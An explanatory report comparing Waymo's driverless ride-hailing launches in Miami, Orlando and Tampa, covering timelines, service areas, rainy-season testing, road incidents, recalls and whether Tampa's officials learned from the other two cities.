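On 18 November 2025, Waymo announced that its cars would go driverless in Orlando "over the coming weeks", according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Self-driving cars coming to Orlando. Here's when Waymo launches* (2025). It opened rides to invited members of the public on 24 February 2026, the same day as in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. In Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, Mayor Dyer credited the launch to several months of work with the company and called the cars another safe way to get around the area. He also took the first official ride, found it smooth and felt confident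 about residents' safety, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo launches driverless ride service in Orlando*.

WKMG ClickOrlando's *Waymo self-driving cars officially launches Orlando service. Here's what to know* listed liability, insurance, dealings with police and driving in severe weather as unsettled questions. Florida had settled the insurance requirement in 2019, but the question of severe weather was still open when Waymo reached Tampa.

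More than 60,000 riders had used Waymo's Orlando service by the time it opened to everyone on 15 April. It covered 60 square miles, including downtown and the tourism district, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). The article's subheading mistakenly gives a "60-mile radius", which would be more than 11,000 square miles. Refresh Miami wrote that day that the Orlando cars didn't go to the theme parks, but WKMG's reporter Alex Cook took one to SeaWorld. Perhaps the restriction applied only to some parks, or the car stopped outside.

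Cook's ride was uneventful. It took about 20 minutes and cost $11.80, while the Uber back cost $8.98. The Uber driver said "I hate them" about Waymo's cars, because they were doing his job.

News outlets do not appear to have reported any Waymo crash in Orlando, but that is weak evidence that the service is safer there than in Miami. Orlando's service is newer and never used freeways, and a collision without injuries can appear in federal data without making the news.

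### The three cities side by side

| | Miami | Orlando | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement of a service | 5 December 2024 | 18 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
| Safety drivers leave | Week of 18 November 2025 | Planned for the weeks after 18 November 2025 | Between 8 July and 12 August 2026 |
| First public rides, by invitation | 22 January 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
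| Open to everyone | 15 April 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Months from announcement to first public rides | 13.6 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| Months from first driverless runs to first public rides | 2.1 | At most 3.2 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Months from first public rides to opening to everyone | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Service area | 60 square miles at launch, 100 by late February, larger since May | 60 square miles in April | Nearly 50 square miles at launch |
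| Vehicles | Jaguar I-PACE | Jaguar I-PACE | Jaguar I-PACE in testing, possibly the Ojai for riders |
| Freeways | From April to November 2026, for riders who asked | No | No |
| Airport | Promised "soon" in January, no service by April | Not part of Waymo's launch announcements | No service announced |

The times from announcement to public rides are the least useful numbers in the table, because Waymo announced before testing in Miami but only after almost five months of collecting data in Orlando. By this measure, Orlando seems to have been more than four times as fast as Miami. Counting from the day WKMG filmed the car, Orlando took eight months, close to Tampa's nine.

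The length of the invitation stage is also mostly a business matter. Waymo lets people in as it adds cars, and a shorter waiting list doesn't make the driving worse. Much the same is true of airport trips, which depend on the airport operator's permission.

Tampa had the shortest period of employee-only driverless rides for which dates are available. It lasted between three and eight weeks, compared with nine in Miami. The difference matters a little, though by the summer of 2026 Waymo had far more driverless experience, some of it in Florida, than it had the previous autumn.

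### Tampa's safety drivers missed most of the rainy season

Tampa falls between Miami and Orlando in how long Waymo drove with people behind the wheel. Waymo drove in Miami for most of 2025 before removing its safety drivers. It had at least five months with them in Orlando and about seven or eight in Tampa, counting from the first reports of mapping there in December. These periods don't show how many miles the cars covered.

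Central and southern Florida get most of their rain between June and September. In Miami and Orlando, Waymo's cars drove through the summer of 2025 with a person at the wheel, and the public services then opened in the dry months. In Tampa, Waymo mapped and tested through the winter and spring, removed the safety drivers in July or early August, and began inviting public riders during the thunderstorm season. Tampa's safety drivers could have seen at most ten weeks of the wet season, and perhaps only five.

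Waymo could answer that software trained to drive through downpours in Miami doesn't need to be retrained for them in Tampa. This is probably right about driving in rain, since rain is much the same in both cities. But flooding is more local, because which streets fill with water, and how fast, depends on Tampa's own drains and slopes, which Waymo can't learn about from a summer in Miami.

Waymo had also expressed more confidence about handling Florida's weather than the evidence supported. In January it said its technology could handle the city's "sudden tropical downpours", and in April it said it had prepared for them in both cities. Five days after the April statement, one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the recall that followed covered the driving system in Miami's cars.

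It would have been more accurate to say that the cars could drive in heavy rain but might not stop for a flood. Waymo had probably not noticed the difference between the two until the incident in San Antonio.

### Roads, cars and crowds

Miami's freeways make its record harder to apply to Tampa. A mistake at 65 mph does far more harm than the same mistake at 35, so a bad freeway crash in Miami would have been no reason to expect one in Hyde Park. Miami's causeways may be more relevant. If Waymo connects Tampa with St. Petersburg by the Gandy Bridge, a car that froze there, as one appeared to on the Venetian Causeway, would hold up traffic, and an ambulance behind it would have nowhere to turn off.

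The generation of the vehicle also matters, though it is hard to say how much. The Miami filings list version 10 of the fifth-generation system in a June 2025 crash, when a test driver was still aboard (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025)), and version 11 a year later. The public therefore rode with newer software than Miami's safety drivers had supervised. If Tampa's riders get the Ojai, their cars will also have different sensors, so Miami's record with the Jaguars will apply to them less directly.

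Orlando has more tourist traffic than Tampa. Visitors in rental cars hesitate and turn late, and hotel entrances are constantly busy with people and luggage, conditions like those in which the Miami passenger opened a door into a passing car. Tampa's difficult crowds come in bursts, when a game or concert ends.

Waymo told CBS News that thousands of fans used its cars when Miami hosted World Cup matches in June and July. If those rides went well, the company had reason to feel ready for a Buccaneers game, but one of its cars drove into oncoming traffic after one in Tampa. Either whatever confused that car didn't come up on Miami's match days, or it did and nobody told the public.

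### Did Miami and Orlando answer Tampa's concerns?

Miami and Orlando's experience with crashes was mildly reassuring but too limited to be conclusive. Refresh Miami reported about 100,000 rides in Miami by mid-April. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each ride was five miles, that would be half a million miles, too few for a useful comparison with human drivers. Refresh Miami may also have confused riders with rides, since its figure plus Orlando's 60,000 riders comes close to the "over 150,000 riders" that Waymo gave for both cities.

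The two services must have driven much farther by September, but Waymo's published safety data still left Florida out. In April, the company had told Floridians that its 92% reduction in serious crashes "carries into every mile we drive in Florida". That may turn out to be true, but the published data can't confirm it.

The worry that the cars would behave strangely in ordinary traffic did prove justified in Miami. Within about four months, people there had seen Waymos stall on a causeway, freeze in a turn lane and stop so often that an officer pulled one over. Nobody reported an injury in these incidents. The sensible lesson for Tampa was to prepare for occasional blocked lanes and some confused police officers.

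The emergency-scene problem is harder to judge from Waymo's record in Florida. The traffic stop went smoothly enough, but pulling over for one officer is much easier than following hand signals at a shooting. Of the three defects that led to recalls, Florida's driverless cars should have avoided only the school bus error, because Waymo finished correcting it on 17 November 2025, the same week it removed the safety drivers in Miami. That correction didn't address the other reasons Waymos kept passing school buses in Austin.

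Neither Waymo nor the local authorities appear to have announced a change in response to any of the Miami incidents. The clearest change in Miami's service, the end of freeway rides, followed mistakes in California.

Hardly anyone in Tampa seems to have brought up Miami or Orlando. That is easy to explain for the people who spoke in November and December 2025, because no member of the public had yet ridden in either city. They drew their comparisons from farther away, since Clendenin had ridden in Los Angeles and Sacone lived in Austin. By the summer, Miami and Orlando could have served as examples, but the officials, the lobbyist and the lawyer in Gomez's explainer aren't on record as mentioning them. When FOX 13 Tampa Bay listed Waymo's past problems in September, it used examples from San Francisco, Atlanta and Austin.

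Tampa's public radio station carried the Associated Press report on Orlando's launch in February, which included a few lines about training sessions for local fire crews. The story treated Orlando as a sign that Waymo was coming closer. Nobody seems to have asked what has happened in Orlando since.

A Tampa police commander could easily have asked a colleague in Miami how often officers there call Waymo's hotline and how long they wait for an answer. This would not have required a new law or Waymo's permission.
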